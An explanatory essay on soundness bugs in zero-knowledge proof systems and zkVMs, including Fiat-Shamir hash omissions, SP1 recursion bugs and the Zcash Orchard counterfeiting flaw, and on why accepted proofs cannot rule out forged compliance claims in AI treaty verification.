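| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |

Expander's team took two to three months to fix the bug and Ceno's team took about four, while the other teams needed less than a week. An inspectorate that relied on Ceno would have spent those months checking proofs with software that outsiders knew how to get false proofs past.

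OtterSec gives several reasons why separate teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the live version of a protocol, which needs no hash, so they often don't specify what a hash should cover. Modern proof systems also have layers, and the programmers of each may assume another layer hashes a given value. Because every hash takes time, teams are also under pressure to skip values that seem harmless.

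One known precaution is to build the software so that everything the prover sends goes into the hash automatically. Binius64 largely worked this way, but its public inputs and outputs reached the verifier software by a separate route, and nobody had added them to the hash.

### Why the tests passed

An honest prover calculates its values, derives the challenge and sends the true result. It never changes a value after seeing the challenge. Its proofs therefore pass whether or not the hash is complete, and a team could run millions of honest tests without noticing the bug. Developers also use *fuzzers*, programs that feed software random or slightly damaged data. A forger can calculate the one false value of v that balances the equation, but a fuzzer that changes v at random has almost no chance of hitting it.

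Better tests imitate a dishonest prover. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) describes a fuzzer that deliberately makes a zkVM compute something incorrectly, then checks whether the proof still passes. One of the RISC Zero bugs it found earned a $50,000 bounty, although auditors had already examined the system.

Even this approach tests only some of the ways a prover can cheat. Takahashi and colleagues point out that after Arguzz introduces an error, the zkVM's ordinary software fills in the rest of the record, including many helper values that a malicious prover could write itself. In one system, Valida, two helper values marked whether an instruction was a conditional jump, but no equation tied them to the actual instruction. A prover could set them falsely and change the order in which a program's instructions ran. Arguzz could not have produced this forgery, because the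 ordinary software always sets those two values correctly.

Takahashi and colleagues built a tool called ZEBRA that searches the possible records directly. In their own comparison, ZEBRA found eleven new bugs in five zkVMs, while Arguzz found none in six hours on each one. ZEBRA examines one table of the record at a time, so it can miss errors in how the tables fit together. It also doesn't check the verifier software or the cryptographic protocol, where OtterSec found its six bugs.

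### How far one bug reaches

Some soundness bugs affect a single calculation, and others affect every proof the software checks. Takahashi and colleagues grade the bugs they found partly by which programs they affect, calling a bug "critical" if it affects arbitrary programs and "high" if it affects only programs that use a certain family of instructions, such as those that read memory. For AI proofs, a bug's location also determines which claims a developer could forge.

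The training design needs a special circuit for logarithms only to calculate the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. A flaw in that circuit would let a developer misstate the loss, but the compute total would still be correct. The flaw would matter more for another kind of proof that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes, in which a developer shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. If that score depended on the faulty logarithm, the developer could claim a better score than the model achieved.

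A flaw in a rarely used circuit can still do serious damage. The design uses its circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, only to compare the developer's records with the network tap's. A flaw in that circuit could let a developer pass off invented records as a match for the real traffic, which the tap is meant to prevent.

When a missing check affects the zkVM's ordinary instructions, the damage depends on which of those instructions the checker uses. NIST's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail* lists division and remainder among the instructions affected by RISC Zero's missing constraint of June 2025, but the flaw affected so many others that few useful programs could avoid every affected instruction.

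A bug in the compute counter lets someone forge the total. The claim that training followed the declared procedure and the proof of which model gave an answer could both still be sound. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using the same kind of counter for the number of training steps and for how much of each type of training a run includes. If programmers copied the faulty code into those counters, the bug would spread to them.

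A bug in the compute counter would not affect other users of the zkVM, just as the errors in Google's checking program did not affect other users of SP1. It would also be harder to find, because blockchain companies have a financial reason to examine the zkVM but would not run the compute counter.

The commitment checks, which tie hints to published fingerprints, account for less than 0.1 percent of the constraints in the training design's proofs, yet nearly everything else depends on them. If a developer could open a fingerprint to values it had never committed to, it could answer each challenge with whatever data looked right. It could show permitted training examples in place of forbidden ones, or weights from a narrower model than the one it had trained. It could then forge claims about data and procedure, and also the compute total, except that the tap would still reveal extra steps.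 In a system for proving replies, the same kind of flaw would let a provider use a cheaper model under the approved model's fingerprint.

**The core verifier.** If the software accepts false proofs in general, a developer can forge any claim that depends on it, whether about compute, procedure, data or replies. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' formula for the chance that a falsified run escapes detection shows how completely this undoes the other safeguards. Leaving out several terms, it is

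$$\varepsilon \le (1-f)^{k} + (1+k)\,\varepsilon_{\text{zkVM}} + \text{other terms}$$

where f is the fraction of steps the developer falsified, k is the number of steps the auditor samples, and ε_zkVM is the chance that the zkVM accepts a false proof. With 1 percent of steps falsified and a thousand samples, the first term is about 0.00004. The second is normally so small that it can be ignored. If the developer can forge proofs at will, ε_zkVM becomes 1 and the second term becomes 1,001. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the formula no longer guarantees anything, and taking more samples only makes the second term larger.

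A bug in the core circuits can do as much damage. Takahashi and colleagues found that a prover using Valida could get an accepted proof for any program without running it. If an auditor had treated the checker's normal completion as evidence of compliance, the prover could have passed the audit without ever starting the checker. Valida's developers have fixed this bug.

### Proofs about proofs

A zkVM usually splits a long computation into pieces, called shards, and proves each one separately. It then proves that all the shard proofs are valid, and may repeat this step until one short proof remains. The training design relies on this method, known as recursion. Recursion means that a system can contain two verifiers, either of which can have a bug that the other lacks: an ordinary program that checks shard proofs directly, and a circuit that checks them inside another proof.

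GCVE's *GHSA-63X8-X938-VX33* (2026) describes a bug in the recursive circuit of SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2. The circuit used a table's dimensions to check a commitment and again to evaluate the committed data, but did not force the two sets of dimensions to match. A malicious prover could turn a shard proof that the ordinary program would reject into a recursive proof that passed. An auditor who received only the final short proof could not have examined the bad shard proof. OSV's *GHSA-63x8-x938-vx33* (2026) rates the bug's severity at 8.9 out of 10, far above its score for RISC Zero's missing constraint.

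An older SP1 bug affected the ordinary program instead. According to *SP1 Security Update*, by Succinct, the company that makes SP1, the bug compromised direct checks of shard proofs but not the compressed proofs that blockchains use. Succinct had prepared the recursive checking programs in advance with honest values, so a prover had nothing to manipulate there. Two audit firms had examined the code before Succinct's team found the bug while working on a new version. The update also describes a missing check in the recursive verifier that did break soundness.

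Bugs can also combine. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two vulnerabilities that together let a prover generate false proofs. An inspectorate that assessed each flaw on its own could underestimate both.

### The cost of the second forgery

Most of the work in forging a proof is finding the bug and learning to exploit it. For the Google proof, the researcher at Trail of Bits had to analyse the compiled program, build elliptic curve arithmetic out of individual logic operations, and find a way to save 113 qubits. The firm published the resulting code, so anyone who had the unpatched software could then produce a similar proof without repeating the research.

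OtterSec turned two of the bugs it had found into a public contest. It set up servers running Jolt and Nexus and invited readers to prove a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, with T-shirts for the first ten to succeed. A written explanation was meant to be enough for a skilled stranger to repeat the attack.

A state or developer could automate the method, because software can solve the same equations with different numbers for each new false claim. The prover must still generate a proof, which should take roughly as much computation as an honest one. For claims about a compute ceiling, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving takes a tiny fraction of the computation used for training.

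The forger must keep its false claims consistent. A false total in one proof has to match the next proof's starting point, and the records must still fit anything the auditor can observe directly. A software update could also fix the bug, even if the developers didn't know about it. Updates can also introduce new bugs. For example, the recursive bug in SP1 version 6 did not exist in version 5.

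## Why more accepted proofs do not reveal a bug

An advertised error rate such as 2^−128 applies only if a proof system's circuits and software match the design. A treaty partner or inspectorate needs to know how likely the software it actually runs is to accept a false claim.

A prover can get a false claim accepted in two ways. It may hold a bug that works for that claim, in which case the software accepts the proof every time. Otherwise it has to rely on luck. If p is the chance that it holds such a bug and ε is the advertised error rate, then

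$$\Pr[\text{false claim accepted}] = p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon \approx p + \varepsilon$$

If p is one in a thousand and ε is 2^−128, the total is about one in a thousand. Stronger cryptography would make no practical difference, because ε changes only the 39th decimal place. The total falls noticeably only if p falls, which means the software is less likely to have such a bug, the prover is less likely to have found it, or the bug is less likely to help with the claim the prover wants to make.

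### Small risks and fallible calculations

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same argument about catastrophes. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound, and the argument could be wrong. If q is the chance that the argument is flawed, r is the risk that the report calculated and s is the risk if the argument is flawed, then

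$$\text{full risk} = (1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report claimed. The assumed chance of a flaw is at the low end of a statistical estimate they cite, so it is not pessimistic. That estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every journal got the scrutiny that leading ones do.

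One of their cases is the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, far more than the risk it calculated. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a gap in the analysis after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still tiny.

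*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider. One physicist had spoken of a disaster probability below 10^−40. The cryptographers' figure of 2^−128, about 3 × 10^−39, is almost as small and just as unlikely to be the largest source of error.

In the collider cases, a mistake in a physicist's argument does not make the Earth more fragile, so s can stay low. Ord and colleagues also leave deliberate fraud aside. In AI verification, a prover may be looking for the mistake, and once it has a working bug, its false claim passes with near certainty. The second product then has only one small factor. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw added one in a million to the risk in the catastrophe example, but a one in a thousand chance that the prover has a bug adds about one in a thousand to the risk of accepting a false claim.

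A verifier who suspects that the one in a thousand figure is invented could be 90 percent confident in the advertised error rate and give only 10 percent weight to a bug risk of one in a thousand. The total risk would still be one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues answer a similar doubt about their own method in the same way. They suppose that it has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, and the one in a billion estimate still rises about a hundredfold.

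When an estimate starts at 10^−20 or less, almost any correction for uncertainty raises it, although such corrections can lower estimates in other cases.

### What more samples can and cannot do

In the training design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor checks random entries from a table of intermediate results. If the developer has falsified a fraction f of the entries and the auditor samples k of them, the chance of missing every false one is

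$$P_{\text{miss}} = (1-f)^k$$

With f at 1 percent and k at 4,605, this comes to about 10^−20. The calculation assumes the software correctly checks each entry it samples. The design's full error formula has a term for the cryptographic soundness of the zkVM, but no term for mistakes in its code. The table below adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the developer knows of a bug that defeats the check.

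| Entries sampled | Chance of missing a 1% deviation, if the software is correct | Chance including the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.66% | 0.76% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 0.104% |
| 4,605 | about 10^−20 | 0.100% |
| 8,840 | about 2^−128 | 0.100% |

Beyond about 690 samples, the bug is the larger risk. Extra samples do not lower that risk, because they all go through the same faulty check.

Larger samples still help catch smaller deviations. To keep the miss probability at 10^−20 when only 0.1 percent of the entries are false, the auditor needs 46,052 samples. Sampling training steps raises a similar problem. If a developer falsifies one step out of 100,000 and the auditor examines 1,000, the auditor has only about a 1 percent chance of catching it, even if the software has no bugs. One false step would hardly matter for a compute ceiling, but it might matter for a rule about what data a developer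 may use.

A second proof from the same system doesn't help either. Over n proofs of false claims, the chance that all of them pass is p + (1 − p)ε^n, where p is the probability that the prover has a bug to exploit and ε is the chance that a proof passes by luck without one. The second term shrinks with every proof, but p doesn't change, because the prover either has the bug or doesn't. Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument reduces the risk of error if it is independent of the first. Another run of the same software isn't independent, because it has the same bugs.

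### One accepted proof, then a million

Suppose that before seeing any proof, a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has broken the limit, and a 5 percent chance that a violator knows of a bug that would hide the violation. Assume that honest proofs always pass, and ignore ε because it is tiny.

It helps to picture 1,000 developers like this one. Of these, 800 comply, and their proofs pass. The other 200 violate, and 10 of them hold a bug, so 10 false proofs pass as well and 190 violators fail. The verifier accepts 810 proofs in total, 10 of them false:

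$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.01}{0.81} \approx 1.2\%$$

This is a large improvement on 20 percent. But if the verifier asks for another proof of the same claim, the same 810 developers pass. After a million proofs, 10 of them are still violators and the probability is still 1.2 percent. A later proof helps only if it tests something the earlier proofs did not, such as a violation they did not cover or new software in which the bug no longer works.

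The training design's checking program is public, so a forger could test each proof on its own machine and submit only those that pass. Verifiers therefore cannot count on a forger eventually submitting a proof that fails.

The verifier doesn't learn that the bug exists, either. Suppose that compliant developers are also 5 percent likely to hold it. Then 50 of the 1,000 developers do, and all 50 are among the 810 that pass. The chance that an accepted developer holds a bug is 50/810, or 6.2 percent. This is slightly higher than the 5 percent chance before it submitted anything, because only developers without a bug failed.

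Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, call forgeries "invisible by construction", because the attacker submits only a proof that the verifier accepts. Honest proofs do not expose the bug either. In one of their examples, an instruction in the zkVM OpenVM adds −1, which the processor encodes as 4,095. The circuit stored that number in two pieces, as 255 + 15 × 256, but did not check that the second piece was at most 15. A dishonest prover could write 31 instead and make the circuit use 8,191. An honest prover always writes 15, so its proofs pass with or without the check. A missing constraint in Zcash's Orchard system went unnoticed for four years.

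The 1.2 percent depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent. With the same 20 percent prior, other assumptions give these results:

| Chance that a violator holds a working bug | Chance of violation after any number of accepted proofs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

### Provers that violate only when they hold a bug

In the example, whether a state violated was unrelated to whether it had a bug. A careful state would violate only if it had a bug that would hide the violation. Every proof would then pass, whether the state had violated or complied, so an accepted proof should not change the verifier's belief about which it did. The last row of the table shows this case.

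The proof requirement still helps because it can deter developers who don't know of a bug they can exploit. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 developers would like to break the limit, and that 10 of those 200 know of such a bug. Without the requirement, all 200 might break the limit. If they have to submit proofs, the 190 who don't know of a bug comply, at least if the likely penalty outweighs what they would gain. The verifier then accepts all 1,000 proofs, even though 1 percent of the developers are breaking the limit.

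That 1 percent is close to the earlier 1.2 percent, but the verifier could have calculated it before seeing any proofs, from its estimates of how many developers were tempted and how many of those held a bug. If 100 of the 200 tempted developers held a bug instead of 10, there would be ten times as many violations, but the verifier would still see 1,000 accepted proofs and could not tell from them that its estimate was wrong.

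Real provers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Some may commit a violation without having a bug because they expect the auditor's samples to miss the violation, and a proof can still catch them. But provers that spend more effort looking for a bug are more likely to have one, and a prover planning a violation has more reason to look. A verifier that used the average chance of having a bug would therefore underestimate the chance that a violator has one.

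### How often people find soundness bugs

The verifier can't learn p from accepted proofs, so it has to estimate p from other evidence. The published record shows that soundness bugs are common in this kind of software, but it is only enough for a rough estimate of p.

In the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, 88 percent of the flaws broke soundness, but that share is little help in estimating how many systems have such a flaw. The survey's audit data come closer to a rate. Of the 107 security audit reports covered, 75, or about 70 percent, described at least one flaw specific to the proof technology.

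That figure describes code before the developers repaired what the auditors had found, so it does not give the share of systems that are unsound today. It also covers only projects whose audit reports the researchers could obtain. Auditors reported many of the flaws without a working exploit, and some may have been harmless in practice. Still, if most audits find flaws, a verifier shouldn't assume that code written by a capable team is sound.

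Chaliasos and colleagues found no publicly disclosed malicious attack on these systems. They add that attacks can be especially hard to detect in systems that keep users' data private. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a theft of about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a privacy service on a blockchain. If a state forged a compliance proof, no money would go missing to reveal the forgery.

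Newer studies test zkVMs directly, which is more relevant to the training design. In 2025, Hochrainer and colleagues tested six zkVMs with their fuzzer Arguzz and found eleven bugs in three of them. In November 2026, Wen and colleagues reported 14 previously unknown bugs after testing six leading zkVMs, including at least one that Arguzz had also tested. The developers have patched all 14. Both teams looked for bugs that block honest proofs as well as bugs that permit forged ones, so neither total is a count of soundness bugs alone.

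Wen and colleagues' tool, BEAK, starts from a list of 60 corner cases that zkVMs of this type have to handle, such as division by zero. It writes programs that reach those cases, then alters the witness there to see whether the constraints still accept it. Of 37 known bugs, BEAK detected 25 and Arguzz 5. A version of BEAK without the parts that target corner cases found all 9 bugs that produce a crash or a wrong result, but none of the 28 missing constraints. A large amount of ordinary testing can therefore leave a verifier's estimate of p almost unchanged.

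Kolozyan and colleagues tested how reliable a clean result from existing security tools is by running six of them on 70 real bugs in circuits written in Circom, a popular language for writing such circuits. When given only the faulty code, the tools together caught 32 of the 70 bugs, or 45.7 percent. On complete projects, which a verifier would have to check, they caught 11 of 56, or 19.6 percent. The tools detected every isolated case of a simple omission, in which a program assigned a value that no equation constrained, but none of the mistakes in a circuit's overall design.

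Suppose a verifier thinks there is an even chance that a project contains one soundness bug. It runs all six tools and they report nothing. If the tools had a 19.6 percent chance of catching the bug, the chance that the project contains it falls only from 50 to about 45 percent. The tools might do worse on bugs that nobody has found, because people had already found all 70 bugs in the study by other means.

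### Estimating the bugs nobody has found

The number of bugs found depends on how many exist, how hard people looked, and what methods they used. Fourteen new bugs could mean that few remain, because the developers have now fixed fourteen, or that many remain, because one new method immediately found fourteen that earlier searches had missed. Public lists rarely record searches that found nothing, and they leave out any bug whose finder kept it secret.

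A verifier could try to estimate the number of undiscovered bugs with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If most of the second catch is marked, the lake probably holds few others. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. With bugs, two teams' findings would take the place of the two catches. If each team found 10 bugs and 5 were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The teams would have found 15 between them, leaving an estimated 5 undiscovered.

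The method works only if every bug is about equally easy to find and the searches are independent. In Wen and colleagues' set of 37 known bugs, BEAK found 25 and Arguzz found 5, all of which were among BEAK's 25. The formula therefore estimates a total of 25 × 5 / 5 = 25 bugs, which would leave none to find, but both tools missed the other 12. A bug that is hard for one tool to find tends to be hard for another, so the overlap makes the search look more complete than it is.

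Some bugs also lie outside the code that a tool tests. BEAK tests a zkVM's constraints and the component that runs programs, but not the underlying cryptographic code, where OtterSec found the same omission in six proof systems.

A verifier can still make a rough estimate by breaking the problem into parts, as Ord and colleagues recommend for scientific arguments, which they divide into theory, model and calculation. In the training design, the parts could be the eight precompiles, the checking program and the zkVM. If each of these ten parts had an independent 1 percent chance of containing a serious soundness bug, the chance of at least one such bug would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. If a determined developer had a 50 percent chance of finding and using a bug that existed, p would be about 5 percent, the figure in the example above.

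For the zkVM, 1 percent is probably too low, given the three flaws that RISC Zero's developers disclosed in 2025. A formal proof of correctness could justify a lower figure, but only for the parts it covers. Kolozyan and colleagues found that existing efforts to verify zkVMs mostly cover the constraints and leave other key parts unverified.

If the zkVM instead had a 50 percent chance of containing such a bug, the chance of at least one in the whole system would be about 54 percent. If the developer still had a 50 percent chance of finding it and being able to use it, p would be about 27 percent. The remaining chance of a violation in the example would then be 6 percent instead of 1.2 percent, however many proofs the verifier accepted.

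## The Zcash Orchard flaw and why its use could not be ruled out

From May 2022 to June 2026, the payment network Zcash checked private payments with a circuit that lacked one constraint. The circuit was used for Orchard, the network's main *shielded pool* (a part of the ledger where zero-knowledge proofs hide who pays whom and how much). Anyone who knew about the missing constraint could have created money in Orchard, and no one can tell from the proofs accepted over those four years whether anyone did. Orchard is the closest real case to the problem a treaty partner would face if it learned that it had relied on unsound software for years.

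### Spending the same coin twice

Orchard holds money as *notes*, hidden records that each assign an amount of ZEC, the network's currency, to an address. To spend a note, the owner publishes its *nullifier*, a kind of serial number calculated from the note and one of the owner's secret keys. The network keeps a list of published nullifiers and rejects any repeats. Outsiders can't match a nullifier to a note, so the list prevents double spending without revealing which note anyone spent.

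This works only if each note has a single nullifier. A spender who could substitute a different secret key would get a different nullifier and could spend the note again. The circuit therefore has to check the key, which it does indirectly. It uses the secret key to calculate another number, the viewing key, and tests that against two values in the note's address, a base and a product:

$$\text{product} = \text{viewing key} \times \text{base}$$

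Suppose a note's address has base 7 and product 42, so the true viewing key is 6. A cheater who uses the wrong secret key might get a viewing key of 3. The test should then fail, because 3 × 7 is 21, not 42. But Orchard's circuit never checked that the number it multiplied was the note's own base, so the cheater could enter 14 instead of 7 and pass, because 3 × 14 is 42.

| Spend | Viewing key | Base entered | Product | Nullifier |
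|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 7 | 42 | A |
| First forgery | 3 | 14 | 42 | B |
| Second forgery | 2 | 21 | 42 | C |

The three payments would appear on the network as unrelated, each with a new nullifier. In the real circuit, the base and product are points on an elliptic curve, and multiplying means adding a point to itself many times. Working back from an address to its viewing key would require breaking the cryptography, but finding a base that fits a chosen viewing key would not.

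GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) traces the error to two lines of code. A constraint kept the base the same throughout the circuit's long multiplication loop, but nothing forced it to start as the note's base. The programmers had used a command that writes a value into the witness without constraining it, where they needed one that also requires the value to equal the original. The repair replaced the first command with the second at the start of the loop, and the existing constraint then kept the correct base in every later step.

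The same gap allowed theft. The key that authorises a payment is also used to derive the viewing key, so a thief could substitute his own signing key and spend someone else's note. He would first need the note's contents, which he might learn by breaking into the owner's software wallet. He could then take the money even if the owner kept her spending keys on a separate hardware device.

### From private report to repair

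Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash's development, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws in the protocol. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby found the flaw the next day while using the model in a targeted review of the Orchard circuit (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*). With the model's help, he also wrote a complete exploit. On a private test network, the exploit produced as much counterfeit ZEC as he wanted.

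He reported the flaw that night to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers led the repair.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May, 05:53 | Hornby reports the flaw privately |
| 30 May, 12:30 | ZODL acknowledges the report |
| 2 June, about 03:30 | The network freezes Orchard |
| 3 June, 04:05 | Orchard reopens with the corrected circuit |

The freeze, a temporary rule under which the network's computers rejected every transaction involving Orchard, came about 70 hours after the report. Josh Swihart, ZODL's founder, said the team wanted to remove the danger before revealing the full problem, according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*. In its release notes, Zcash (2026) told operators that the upgrade was urgent but described it only as fixes for "several consensus and denial-of-service vulnerabilities". If the developers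 had published the corrected circuit while Orchard was still open, anyone could have worked out the attack by comparing it with the old one.

The repair took another day. Verifier software checks proofs against a *verifying key* that is specific to one circuit, so the corrected circuit needed a new key. The whole network had to adopt that key at the same moment.

Freezing Orchard stopped its payments, but if an inspectorate stopped accepting a developer's proofs, the developer could continue the training run while everyone waited for new software.

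### Why the old proofs contain no trace

Zcash's ledger still holds the Orchard proofs from those four years, but investigators can't tell from them whether anyone used the flaw. A proof shows that some witness satisfies the circuit, and zero knowledge hides which one. The faulty circuit accepted both an honest spender's keys and a forger's false keys with a matching base. A forger's proof would therefore have been valid, and the false keys would have stayed hidden.

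The proofs don't reveal their witnesses, so no one can now go through the ledger and check each base against the note it came from. The nullifiers don't help either, because one made with a false key looks just like one made with the correct key.

Any forgery might have left indirect evidence. A forger who spent a note many times and then merged the proceeds would create payments with unusual numbers of inputs and outputs. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, looking for such payments is possible but inconclusive, because normal private activity also varies a good deal.

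The theft variant is easier to notice than double spending, which has no victim at the moment it happens. The owner of a stolen note eventually finds that she cannot spend it, or sees its nullifier already on the ledger, but she may not be able to tell whether someone exploited this flaw or simply stole her keys.

### Would a state have found it?

Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw before the repair, but they tell users not to rely on their assessment or anyone else's. All three had a stake in the matter. Zooko Wilcox co-founded both Zcash and Shielded Labs, and Hornby found the flaw under contract. Their arguments are reasonable when applied to ordinary thieves but weaker when applied to a government.

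They point out that the flaw escaped many of the world's best cryptographers for years. This is their best argument because it covers the whole period, but those cryptographers would have reported what they found. If a state's cryptographers had found the flaw in 2023 and kept quiet, the public record would be the same. Hornby's success also suggests that a skilled person who concentrated on this one circuit with good tools could find the flaw fairly quickly. He had been working on Zcash since April and had built custom software to direct the model, so a single day understates the effort, but it was still well within the means of an intelligence agency.

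Wilcox and colleagues also believe that Hornby probably won the race against attackers to find the flaw, because he was skilled and had access to the latest AI tools. That race began in April 2026, when the faulty circuit had already been running for almost four years. Opus 4.8 came out only in late May, the day before Hornby found the flaw. The argument does not cover anyone who had found the flaw earlier by hand. A state might also have had comparable people and models of its own.

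They also cite the speed of the repair. A fast repair protects against someone who learns of a flaw after its discovery, for example through a leak. If a state already knew about this one, the repair would only have stopped it from continuing to use the flaw.

The developers may well be right about Orchard, partly because few governments had much reason to study it, though the developers do not mention this. The pool held about $1.7 billion in July 2026, which would tempt only some states. A state that wanted to break an AI treaty would have a much stronger reason to study the verifier software.

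ZEC lost more than half its price after the disclosure. Asianet Newsable's *Zcash's Ironwood Upgrade Activates Tomorrow After 60-Day 'Wartime Mode' Sprint* reports that Arthur Hayes, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, sold his entire holding. He thought exploitation "extremely unlikely" but objected that nobody could prove it hadn't happened. Hayes could sell, but a treaty partner with the same worry has to choose between staying in the agreement with the doubt unresolved and accusing the other side without evidence.

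### The turnstile

Zcash had a second defence that did not depend on Orchard's proofs. Payments inside a pool are secret, but the amount becomes public whenever ZEC enters or leaves, so the network can keep a running balance for each pool. Zcash's developers call this the *turnstile*. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains that a pool can never release more ZEC than has entered it. The Zcash Foundation, which maintains one of the programs that run the network, quotes the exact rule, which requires every node to reject a block that would make a pool's balance negative.

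Let D be everything that has entered the pool, G the genuine money that has left and C the counterfeit money that has left. The public balance B is then

$$B = D - G - C \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C \le D - G$$

A forger can take out at most D − G, the genuine money that honest users still have in the pool.

Suppose users have deposited 100 ZEC and withdrawn 30. A forger inside the pool makes 1,000 ZEC from nothing. He can withdraw up to 70, and the network will reject anything more. If he takes 50, the public balance drops to 20, although honest users believe they own 70. The first 20 ZEC they withdraw will go through normally, and the remaining 50 will be stuck.

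This explains an apparent conflict between two accounts of the flaw. Wilcox and colleagues write of "unlimited" counterfeiting, meaning that a forger could make any amount of money inside Orchard. The forger could even use it to pay other Orchard users, who could not tell it was counterfeit. The GitHub Advisory Database states that unlimited inflation of the overall supply was impossible, referring to how much could leave Orchard.

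The turnstile tracks only amounts, not whether coins are genuine. If a forger leaves before the honest users, his counterfeits circulate freely and the stranded coins are genuine. ZODL's description, in which genuine ZEC passes through and anything illegitimate stays stranded, is therefore true only if the honest users leave first. A reply to the disclosure on the Zcash forum raised this objection, and Galaxy Research, part of an investment firm, also notes that any shortfall "lands on whoever leaves last". The turnstile also can't detect theft from another user's note, because the total stays the same.

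### Ironwood and the emptying of Orchard

On 28 July 2026, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026), the developers replaced Orchard with a new pool called Ironwood, which uses the corrected circuit with minor changes and comes with a machine-checked proof of its design. Orchard stopped taking new money. Under the Zcash Foundation's *orchard_value_balance_non_negative*, owners can still spend the notes they have there, provided that no net value enters the pool.

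Closing the pool to new deposits matters because they would hide a shortfall. In the example above, the honest users are 50 ZEC short, but they would not notice as long as newcomers deposited at least as much as others withdrew. Without new deposits, the balance can only stay level or fall, so the shortfall will eventually be exposed if people try to withdraw more than the pool holds.

Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC at the changeover. Some 40,000 moved to Ironwood on the first day, and just over 410,000, or about 11 percent, had moved by 30 July. Galaxy Research points out that holders who leave early avoid any shortfall, but the first arrivals in a new pool have a smaller crowd to hide in. CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026) reports that Ironwood held about 85 percent of all shielded ZEC by 26 November. Most of the rest was in Orchard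 and Sapling, an older pool that held about 400,000 ZEC.

Neither CoinGape nor The Block's *'The time to prepare for a cryptographic breakthrough is before it happens'* (2026), which covers the same announcement, mentions the turnstile refusing a withdrawal. So far, this is very weak evidence that nobody used the flaw. Even if someone had stolen from Orchard, the pool could keep paying withdrawals normally until its balance ran out, much as an insolvent bank can for years.

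A refused withdrawal would be strong evidence of counterfeiting, because honest users together can't withdraw more than they put in. But forgery remains possible even if the network never refuses one. A forger may have made counterfeits and never withdrawn them, or may have withdrawn no more than the amount that honest users can't withdraw because they lost their keys. If the owners of 10 of the 70 ZEC in the example have lost their keys, the forger can withdraw 10 and the other honest users can still withdraw all of theirs.

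An Orchard balance of exactly zero would be a sign that someone had used the flaw. Some owners have almost certainly lost their keys and can't withdraw, so if all the money had gone, someone else must have taken their share. Galaxy Research is therefore wrong to argue that if Orchard empties without the turnstile flagging an excess, this would prove that nobody had used the flaw. It would be more reassuring if the balance settled well above zero after everyone who wanted to leave had left. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* expects a permanent remainder of this kind.

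An upgrade on 5 November 2026 dropped the only transaction format that Zcash's first pool, Sprout, could use. The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026) reports that about 12,224 ZEC left in Sprout became unspendable. Withdrawals can therefore no longer show whether the remaining claims on the pool exceeded its balance.

MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reports Wilcox's argument that the new pool, Ironwood, is mainly meant to let anyone confirm the current supply rather than to prove what happened inside Orchard. From the first day, any user could check that no more ZEC was circulating outside Orchard than the rules allowed. A treaty partner would usually care more about the history. If a state used forged proofs to hide its training of a forbidden model in 2024, the model would still exist after a reliable count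 began in 2026.

Some Zcash developers now want to close Sapling too, before anyone finds a flaw in it. A team called Zakura warned in November that advances in mathematics might one day let people forge Sapling's proofs, though it called a practical attack "highly speculative". If an attack became possible, the network would have to freeze the pool before anyone used the attack, because afterwards nobody could tell counterfeit notes from real ones. If the network froze the pool in time, users could later recover their money with a different proof system.

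### What could an AI turnstile count?

The turnstile works because money is conserved. A payment moves ZEC from one place to another without changing the total, and the public ledger records every crossing into or out of a pool. A verifier can therefore place a limit on the damage from forged proofs without knowing anything about the forgery. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a physical limit on compute:

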